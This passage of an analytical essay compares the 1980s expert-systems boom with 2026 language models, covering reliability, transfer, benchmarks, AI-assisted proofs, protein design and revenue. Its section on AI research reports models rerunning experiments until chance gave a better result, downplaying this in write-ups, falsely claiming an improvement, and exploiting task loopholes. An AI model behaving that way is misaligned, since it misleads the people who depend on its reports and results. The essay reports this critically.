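Marcus conceded that a newer model was more likely to get any given question right, so he and Alexander agree that the failure rate falls. They disagree about whether it can fall to a human level. The 2026 results support Alexander's view on the tests that Marcus's side chose, though they don't cover every kind of failure.

On hallucination, Kalai and colleagues partly support Marcus. If they are right, pretraining leads a model to make some false statements, however much text it is trained on. But they reject the claim that a finished model must hallucinate, because it can always decline to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini shows that training can make a model decline much more often. Like expert systems, it gained reliability by answering fewer questions, but its developers can choose how cautious to make it, whereas an expert system covers only what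 somebody has written rules for.

### When mistakes are expensive

Builders of expert systems dealt with brittleness by adding rules, but this became less effective as the rules accumulated. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought many tasks needed only 50 to 1,000 rules for competent performance. Each rule after that covered a rarer case but still had to work with all the existing rules. A thousand rules make about 500,000 pairs that might conflict, and 10,000 make about 50 million. According to Senator, upkeep was one of the costs that helped end the boom.

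A new language model can fail less often on thousands of kinds of question at once, without anyone listing them. By the report's test, this looks like a difference in kind, because nobody has to foresee each exception. Upkeep is still a problem, though a different one, because an update that fixes many errors may introduce others. Lenat and Marcus cite work by Chen and colleagues showing that models' answers to questions such as whether a number is prime could change markedly from one month to the next.

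Users also have more trouble predicting where a language model will fail. A doctor could learn that Mycin was for blood infections and meningitis and use it for nothing else. A language model will answer almost any question, and its mistakes are mixed in with good answers on the same subject.

The acceptable error rate depends on the work. Suppose each answer saves a company £10 and each mistake costs £5,000. The company breaks even if one answer in 500 is wrong, an error rate of 0.2 per cent. Haiku 4.5 got 3.4 per cent of the altered school problems wrong, 17 times the break-even rate. If the error rate halved every year, it would take about four years to fall to 0.2 per cent. For drafting emails, where a mistake might cost £50, 3.4 per cent is already good enough.

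A check that catches 19 out of 20 mistakes would achieve slightly more than those four years of progress, provided it takes little time or money. Computers can do this checking in mathematics and much of programming. As King notes, AI systems connected to proof software can already carry out formally verified deductions. This restores the guarantee that expert systems offered, along with its main weakness, which is that a flawless proof can still answer the wrong question. In medicine or law, an expert usually has to do the checking, and the time this takes reduces the savings.

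## How far language models transfer

Transfer is the improvement on one task that comes from having learned another. If training a model in one field makes the next field easier to learn, experts' labour need not become a bottleneck again. Language models seem to transfer a great deal because they are competent in so many fields, but three different things can give that impression.

A language model's success across many fields may reflect coverage, reuse or novelty. Coverage means the training text included every field the model is good at, as when a student crams Spanish and Italian separately. Reuse means a skill from one field improves another, as when a student learns Italian in half the time because they know Spanish. Novelty means the model solves a problem unlike any it has seen, as when a student deciphers an unknown script.

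Only reuse is transfer in the strict sense. Showing it requires training one model with the first field and another without it, then comparing them on the second. If language models had only coverage, every field would still need its own material, as in earlier AI projects. Novelty matters because general intelligence includes tasks nobody prepared the system for. It is hard to test because almost everything is somewhere in the training text, so Epoch AI looks for somewhat obscure board games.

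### Rules that could not be combined

Builders gave each expert system only the vocabulary its job required. Suppose one medical program records fever as yes or no, and another records a temperature and the time of the reading. A rule from the first can't use a fact from the second until somebody decides what temperature counts as a fever and how old a reading can be. The first program's builders never had to decide this, because their rules assumed one patient at one moment. With hundreds of such shortcuts in each program, merging two programs could take as much work as starting again.

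EMYCIN's engine carried over from blood infections to aircraft wings without trouble, but Mycin's medical rules were no use there. Even CLOT, which also dealt with blood, needed its own rules.

Lenat meant Cyc to supply a shared vocabulary, so that a fact entered for one purpose would serve any other. A language model gets something similar without extra work, because it uses the same tokens and parameters for everything. This sharing makes reuse possible but doesn't show that it happens.

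### What text teaches a model

The first widely noticed evidence of transfer came from GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model by describing each task in the prompt, usually with some worked examples, without changing the model's parameters. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. BERT, an older model trained on far more examples of those tasks, scored 69. GPT-3 also answered 65 per cent of SAT analogy questions correctly, compared with 57 per cent for the average college applicant.

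The web is full of quizzes, so this result could come from similar questions in the training data. Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that were unlikely to appear there. In one, they put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 got 8 per cent right with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with many. But when they spelled words backwards, it got less than 1 per cent right even with examples.

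Gwern recalls that the paper met with "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains. Half a year later, after people had seen what the model could write, many researchers were saying the result had been obvious all along.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment that reuse requires in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on ordinary text first, then worked out how much extra Python the first group would have needed to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, the saving followed a formula:

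D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the amount of Python the model gets, in characters, N is its number of parameters, and D_T is the amount of additional Python that would have helped the model as much as the text did. For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 250 million characters. With ten million characters of Python, D_T is about 380 million, so the text multiplies the supply of Python by roughly 39 instead of 250. Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by about 2.4.

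The models do reuse what they learned from text, and this reuse grows with scale, as proponents need it to. Some of it is probably shallow, because Python files contain many English words and web text usually contains a little code. The benefit also shrinks as Python data becomes plentiful, and small models with a lot of it could even do worse if they were trained on text first. So the experiment supports the claim that general training reduces the data needed to learn a new field, but it provides much less evidence about whether such training improves a model's final performance.

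### Scores that rise together

A model that beats another at history questions usually beats it at programming too. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed two public rankings, the larger with 1,232 models, and found that a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) also found that one dimension explained most of the differences between models, nearly 80 per cent across roughly 100 models, and that three explained about 97 per cent.

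This pattern could arise without a general ability that every task draws on. A developer with more money can train on more of everything, so its models can improve at many tasks even if learning one doesn't help with another. Public rankings also contain many variants of the same few models, which makes the scores look more orderly than they would among independent designs.

The correlation rules out the view that models are bundles of unrelated skills that developers improve one at a time. It doesn't show whether the skills improve together because they rely on a shared ability or because the same budget funds work on all of them.

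### Training in one field and testing in others

Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner test, because researchers can train a model on one subject and look for changes in others. *Logic-RL* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 puzzles about an island where each person either always lies or always tells the truth. The puzzles contain almost no mathematics, but the model's score on AIME, the mathematics competition, rose by 125 per cent relative to its starting score, and its score on AMC, an easier competition, rose by 38 per cent.

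In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other fields, but training it to copy worked solutions often made that performance worse.

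Transfer also depends on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems from six fields. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields, but mostly improved at logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables only when trained on those tasks. Pretraining text contains plenty of the first group and little of the second, so transfer was strongest in the fields that pretraining already covered well.

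That suggests reinforcement learning often brings out skills that models learned in pretraining but did not use. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is awkward evidence for the same view. Rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its score on a standard test by 21 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, which presumably had fewer unused skills to bring out.

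The most likely explanation for these results is that habits transfer more easily than knowledge. A model that learns to write out its steps and check them can do so in any subject, but it gains that habit only once. If so, training on the first few fields would bring large gains everywhere, and training on later ones would bring much smaller gains. The results come from small models, though, and the largest models may behave differently. The useless evaluation designs in METR's November tests at least show that the gains hadn't spread everywhere.

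### Common tasks and rare ones

Sceptics think that language models' broad abilities come from the breadth of their training data. If they are right, a model should do better on material that appears often in its training text than on rare material that is no harder.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that the language models they tested were more accurate at arithmetic when the numbers involved were common in the training text. They used models whose training text was public, so that they could count how often each number appeared. On some arithmetic tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

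In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed distance along the alphabet. The model succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, though the procedure is the same. GPT-4 was also much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula that is common on the web, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

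When the same team tested OpenAI's o1 a year later, its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from about 92 per cent for the most likely answers to 47 per cent for the least likely. So reasoning at length raised accuracy on both but left a large gap.

These results are strong evidence that coverage matters, but fairly weak evidence that it is the only thing that matters. A model that could only repeat what it had seen would score close to zero on the rare cases, and o1 got nearly half of them right. Lenat and Feigenbaum saw expert systems fail abruptly at the edge of their competence, whereas language models get worse gradually as tasks become less familiar, and the decline is more gradual in newer models.

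### Games without instructions

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle in the first test, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-4o about 5 per cent. In December 2024 Chollet reported that o3, which OpenAI had trained on part of the public puzzle set, had scored 75.7 per cent.

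In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games in which the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal without being told. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, gives early scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called a "scandalous figure". Eight weeks later, GPT-6 nearly completed the test. The table gives some of the scores published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

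| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

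Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the two older tests but very differently on the new one. Skill at the grid puzzles evidently didn't carry over to the games by itself, even though both tests are supposed to measure the same ability.

Some of the jump between July and September comes from the test's set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Even the lower score is far above those from the spring. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers features like preserved reasoning fair if they are available to every customer and nobody built them for the test.

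Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and in the set-up with OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. Astra also invented a compact notation for the games, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. In effect, it wrote its own vocabulary for each new problem, which knowledge engineers used to do by hand.

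Some of the games are public, so developers could have practised on similar ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that developers do sometimes train to the benchmark, as a school might teach to the SAT. If that happened here, the model would have learned one type of game thoroughly and then transferred that learning to new but similar games. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent.

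### New theorems

In late 2026, language models helped produce mathematical results that were not in their training data. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

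Alpöge's own contribution is hard to measure. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude completed most of the work, but a specialist chose the direction, so this case doesn't show that Claude would have found the approach alone.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, involved less visible guidance. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents began with a human idea about where to look. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released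 their own heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force.

These are proponents' best examples of novelty, and they refute the claim that language models can only recombine answers people have already written. But the models already knew the field well, because their training text includes a large part of published mathematics, and automatic checking makes the subject unusually easy to practise. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* shows how quickly that practice improved results. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest tier as recently as early 2026, and Fable 5 reached 88 per cent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far a model can go beyond the known results of a well-covered field, but it isn't evidence that the ability carries over to running a hospital.

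### Proteins from a general-purpose model

Protein design is a better test of transfer because specialised programs already do it, while a general model must rely on what it learned elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code.

In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to bind to five targets. The company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that one target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for one.

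GPT-6.2 supplied the three-dimensional shapes, but specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) also notes that RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design, had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, though RFdiffusion and GPT-6.2 were not tested side by side. Redesigning the binding loops of six existing antibody fragments was easier, because the overall structure was already known to work, and 70 per cent of the 182 new sequences bound.

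In August, Anthropic had tried the opposite division of labour, with Claude choosing and running the specialist design programs (Vonk, 2026, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*). Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27 per cent) bound, and at least one succeeded for 14 of the 15 targets. The comparison with OpenAI's figure is loose because the targets differed. Still, an agent that can use the field's best tools probably doesn't need to replace them.

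Both results are impressive for models that also write contracts and poems, and nobody wrote rules about proteins or built an inference engine for them. It is unclear how much of this performance comes from reusing what the models learned in other fields, because the training text must contain an enormous amount of biology, and OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of its computer benchmarks. To separate that reuse from what the models learned directly from biology, someone would have to train a model without the biology text.

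A physics test comes closer to measuring the brittleness that ruined expert systems. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a test in which agents get a sample of unknown material and a simulator of how heat moves through it. Sometimes the simulator leaves out real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint in the sample, and the agents aren't told. At default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled this reliably. Mycin couldn't detect when its rules didn't fit the patient, and most current models still struggle with the same kind of problem.

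### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI found language models weakest at AI research, even though the work should suit them well. They are trained on the literature, they can write code, and experiments produce a score.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The yardstick was a method neither model had seen, which human researchers had recently published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one score per attempt. The published method also uses feedback such as error messages, which helps the model learn which parts of the attempt went wrong.

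Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after accounting for slower training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to the model's claim. Both models also reran almost identical experiments until one gave a better result by chance, and their write-ups played this down or left it out.

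A follow-up suggests that models have trouble running experiments and interpreting noisy results, whether or not they can come up with new ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably read the paper in training, and Fable 5 was given the full text in a separate attempt, but none of them matched the original result. Mathematicians can use software to check every step, whereas a training run takes hours and produces a result that depends partly on chance.

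A single human method is also a weak basis for comparison. Researchers try many things that fail, but Owen and Bye compared the models with a published success. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched it either.

Other tests suggest that the weakness extends beyond one task. Prime Intellect also gave research agents a problem without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method; the winning ingredients resembled ones already in the literature. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems, with 12 hours allowed for the work. Models do better when the goal is narrow and quick to measure. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to cut the time it takes to train a small image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy.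 Fable 5 did best both at this and at exploiting loopholes in the task.

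## Commercial success and general intelligence as separate tests

A model can be worth paying for even if it can't invent training methods. Most customers want ordinary things, such as working code or a summary of a contract, and will buy them if they cost less than the alternatives. A method can therefore make money without leading to general intelligence.

| | Makes money | Loses money |
|---|---|---|
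| Generally intelligent | No case yet | No case yet |
| Not generally intelligent | XCON, which configured Digital Equipment's computers | IBM's Watson in health care |

Watson won the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011, and IBM then lost billions trying to build a health-care business on it, as Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM. Nobody has built a generally intelligent machine, but such a machine could easily fail as a product. If it could do any office job but used $500 worth of computing an hour, few employers would want it.

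Cycorp is a similar case to XCON because it stayed in business without getting near its aim. Military and intelligence agencies probably supplied about half its money before 2010, and since 2016 it has relied on commercial work. Most of that was ordinary data work, such as combining and searching a customer's databases, which Oracle or IBM could also have done. In 2016 MIT Technology Review reported that Lucid, a new company selling Cyc, was developing a personal assistant and talking to banks. Customers evidently found Cyc useful for something, but they would have paid for a good database search whether or not Cyc was learning by itself.

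### The money in expert systems

XCON, also known as R1, worked out which of tens of thousands of parts were needed to fill an order for a Digital Equipment (DEC) computer. The first version had only 480 rules. According to Haigh's earlier column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, almost every account of expert systems explained that XCON cut months off delivery times by removing a long process of review and testing. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave a figure of $25 million for XCON alone.

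By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each per year, a high guess for the time, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings.

Other companies followed. Several hundred expert systems were in industrial use, for jobs from canning soup to planning space missions, according to text from a 1985–86 exhibit in the Computer History Museum's archive. Firms such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors were building systems for their own use around 1985, the year for which Senator puts investment at about $1 billion.

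The savings were real, but they told nobody anything about general intelligence. XCON couldn't have planned a kitchen.

### Why the money left

The boom ended within a few years, partly because rule-based systems were brittle and expensive to maintain. But investors also lost money for reasons that had little to do with these limits.

The clearest example is the Lisp machine, an expensive workstation designed to run Lisp, the language of most AI research. Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold them. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and Senator recounts that the specialised machines couldn't keep up. An investor in Symbolics could lose money even if every expert system worked perfectly, because customers could run them on cheaper computers.

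Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), from a trade newsletter, describes sellers of expert systems struggling while users grew more confident. Several companies that made tools for building these systems had closed in 1987 and 1988. Yet by the newsletter's count, several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use at the end of 1989. Income from mainframe tools doubled in a year from $11 million to $22 million, and tool makers' total income, including consulting, rose from $87.8 million to $104.7 million.

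The newsletter declared that "the AI winter is over". It depended on the industry for its readers, and it admitted that none of its specific numbers were likely to be correct. But it described vendors failing while use grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method had suddenly stopped working.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Start-ups with university connections sold both, but database companies such as Oracle thrived, while most buyers of expert-system software couldn't develop the skills to use it. They had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to automate expertise, and AI specialists were so scarce and expensive that few companies could afford a team like DEC's.

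Senator adds that many expert systems solved too little of the customer's problem. Diagnosis, for example, is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed perfectly would have saved the doctor little time.

Given this history, revenue is weak evidence of general intelligence, and a fall in investment is weak evidence that a method has reached its technical limit.

The 1980s support the lesson about revenue very well. Tool makers' income grew by 19 per cent in 1989, and nothing like general intelligence followed. They support the lesson about investment less neatly. Anyone who took the collapse of the Lisp machine makers as a verdict on rules was reading too much into the price of computers, but anyone who left because of upkeep had noticed a real fault in the method. (That is why a fall in investment is weak evidence and not worthless.)

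Neural networks are better evidence for the second lesson than expert systems are. Haigh quotes Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which dismissed programs that started from a random network because "none of them have met with any degree of success". Every large language model now uses a network of this kind. A student in the 1980s who judged methods by their funding, or by how many pages a textbook gave them, would have picked the wrong one.

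### Rules inside other software

Rule-based methods survived by becoming a feature of other products. Senator reports that Oracle and other database systems added rule processing. This made sense because large companies already kept their records in databases. Several employees might handle one airline reservation over several days, so a separate program that advised just one of them was of limited use.

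Expert system shells moved from Lisp machines to ordinary PCs. One of the commercial tools, ART, influenced CLIPS, which NASA developed in the mid-1980s. Some ideas from the period also became part of object-oriented programming, now a standard way to organise software.

The best-known companies took a long time to disappear. Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, another buyer took over Inference Corporation in 1999, and Teknowledge stopped operating between 2007 and 2010. Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019, by which time few people would have called the rules in a database "AI".

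This makes it hard to say exactly how far the use of expert systems fell. Haigh shows that the phrase "expert systems" became much rarer in books during the 1990s, but the 1990 newsletter had predicted that people would soon replace it with "knowledge-based systems", a name that suited the programs better. Some of the decline may therefore be a change of vocabulary.

### Senator's comparison of the two booms

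Senator measures enthusiasm by counting paper titles at the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and at its sister conference for applications. Senator counts titles containing "expert" for the 1980s and 1990s, and titles mentioning large language models for the 2020s.

| Year | Main conference | Applications conference |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8 | |
| 1982 | 9 | |
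| 1989 | | 6 of 30 |
| 1995 | | 1 of 17 |
| 2022 | 1 | |
| 2023 | 2 | |
| 2024 | 72 | |
| 2025 | 264 | 4 of 9 |

The main conference is far larger than it was in 1980, so the raw jump from 2 to 264 in two years exaggerates the difference between the booms. The applications conference gives a fairer comparison, though the sample is very small. Six of its 1989 titles used the word "knowledge". If none of these was already counted under expert systems, expert systems and related work made up 40 per cent of the papers, compared with 44 per cent for language models in 2025.

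According to Senator, the two booms were similar in several ways. In both, one technique dominated research and attracted business, and applications came later than research. The technique also captured human knowledge and needed special hardware. But there are large differences too. Language models learn from unchecked internet text, and they attract far more money. Corporate investment in AI in 2024 was more than 80 times the 1985 figure, after adjusting for inflation.

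Small companies built Lisp machines in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories. Cheaper general-purpose computers undercut these machines in the 1980s, which hurt investors. The same thing is less likely to happen to AI chips, because Nvidia and the other companies that make them are very rich, and the chips work alongside the rest of a customer's computing equipment. The failure of Lisp machines is therefore a poor guide to what might go wrong now.

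Senator then describes three ways a boom can end:

- Disillusionment, when a technology can't meet inflated expectations. Funding dries up, companies cancel pilots and researchers avoid the term "AI". Senator puts expert systems here.
- Realism, when enthusiasm deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can do, and it becomes one component among others.
- Explosion, when the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

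Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome. He advises researchers to be careful about their claims and to start from a customer's problem rather than from a technology.

The history doesn't divide neatly into these three endings. Expert systems went through disillusionment, but their rules then became a component of other software, which is how Senator describes realism. The internet transformed the world after a crash that ruined many of its investors. A crash in AI shares would therefore leave all three endings possible. None of them requires general intelligence either, since the internet reached the explosion ending without it.

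### The money in 2026

Use of language models is enormous. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, and PPC Land reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. (Many people presumably use both, so one can't add these together.)

Revenue is growing quickly too. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Fortune (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* argued in early 2025, when OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024, that real revenue distinguished this boom from mere speculation. That argument is much stronger now, but it concerns only the commercial test.

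Whether the revenue covers the costs is less clear. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company's shares rose in value, which forced it to revalue notes that investors can exchange for shares. Anthropic's cash flow over the same months was positive. Its ordinary operations made $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations.

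Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company is betting that revenue will keep growing, but growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third.

Investors backed the bet. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that they fell below $83 within a week and that by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above the offer price. Claude's abilities did not fall and rise that sharply in two weeks, so the share price can't be a close measure of them.

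Much of the industry's money is borrowed. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. It also warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

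If lenders lose confidence, even companies with sound technology could run short of money. This matters more for language models than it did for expert systems because scaling is so expensive. A company that can't pay for computers can't train larger models or run as many experiments, so its progress will slow. From outside, this would look much like a technical limit. To tell a funding shortage from a technical limit, observers would have to check whether the models that companies did train still matched predictions based on smaller ones.

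### Whole projects

A better way to judge ability is to give models paid work and see whether they can finish it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) did this with 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields including architecture, video animation and game development. The average project had taken a professional about 29 hours.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. People compare this work with what the freelancer delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The agent's score is the share of projects on which it succeeds. An animation in a file that won't open counts as a failure, however good the animation is.

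The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Performance on these projects is better evidence of general ability than a revenue figure. The projects come from many fields, a program can't grade most of them, and an agent gets no credit for doing only the easy part. Expert systems failed a condition similar to the last one, because they helped with diagnosis but left the rest of a doctor's work unchanged.

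But a project still involves less than a job. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working with a team, and somebody had already turned each client's problem into a written brief. An architect spends a lot of time finding out what the client wants, and the index doesn't test that.

The scores also show that revenue depends little on a model's ability to finish whole projects. GPT-6 Astra failed on almost four in five projects, and Anthropic earned its $17 billion before it released Fable 5.2. Customers pay for help with part of a job and do the rest themselves.

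### The claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail

Senator also repeats a widely quoted claim that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's NANDA project. The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders.

Sixty per cent of the organisations had looked into using an AI tool built for a particular task, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into successful use. So the 95 per cent includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did far better. Fifty per cent of organisations ran a pilot and 40 per cent went on to use them, which is four in five of those that ran a pilot.

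The definition of success was also demanding, since users or executives had to report that a task-specific tool had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved each employee ten minutes a day might never show up in the accounts. The report also found that employees at over 90 per cent of the companies used personal chatbots for work, often without their employer's involvement, and such use does not count as a pilot.

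The claim is therefore a bad summary of a small, unrepresentative study from mid-2025, which predates the models that now earn most of the money. The optimistic surveys aren't much more reliable. The Centre for Future Generations cites one from 2024 in which 39 per cent of respondents reported lower costs and 44 per cent higher revenue, but people who have just bought a new system have reasons to say it works.

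A pilot can fail because the model makes too many mistakes or because nobody connected it to the company's records. Even if 95 per cent of pilots did fail, only failures of the first kind would be much evidence against the method.

### What revenue shows that it did not show in 1985

The $1 billion of 1985 was investment, which reflects what people hope a technology will do. Anthropic's $17 billion is revenue from customers, many of whom pay according to how much they use and can stop if the results disappoint them. Instead, they have mostly spent more. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers spend about nine times as much as a year earlier.

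Customers also pay for improvement. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). This suggests that benchmark gains correspond to something buyers value. It also means a company whose models stopped improving could lose its customers quickly, whereas DEC could keep using XCON for years.

A more important change is that one product now serves very different customers. Many industries also bought expert systems. The 1990 newsletter estimated that manufacturing accounted for 34 per cent of their use, defence and other government agencies for 24 per cent and finance for 18 per cent. But each system had its own rules, so their combined sales showed only how many narrow programs people had built. When a bank, a hospital and a film studio all pay for the same language model, the payments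 are evidence about the range of a single system, which no revenue figure from 1985 could have provided.

A long customer list is still fairly weak evidence of general intelligence, because many customers may be using the model for the same few tasks. Sacra counts about 40 million smaller customers, but they provide only 26 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. About 11,900 large customers provide the rest, and the five largest account for roughly a quarter of all revenue. A bank, a hospital and a film studio may all be paying mainly for help with programming, a field where training is unusually easy. Sales broken down by type of work would be much more informative, especially if they showed customers spending heavily on work that no program can check.

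## Choosing a fair reference class

Sceptics argue that earlier scaling bets failed, so this one probably will too. Forecasting from a track record is often more accurate than judging a project by its details, but the result depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster includes.

### The outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his teammates each estimated how long they would take to write a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Their written estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert admitted that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

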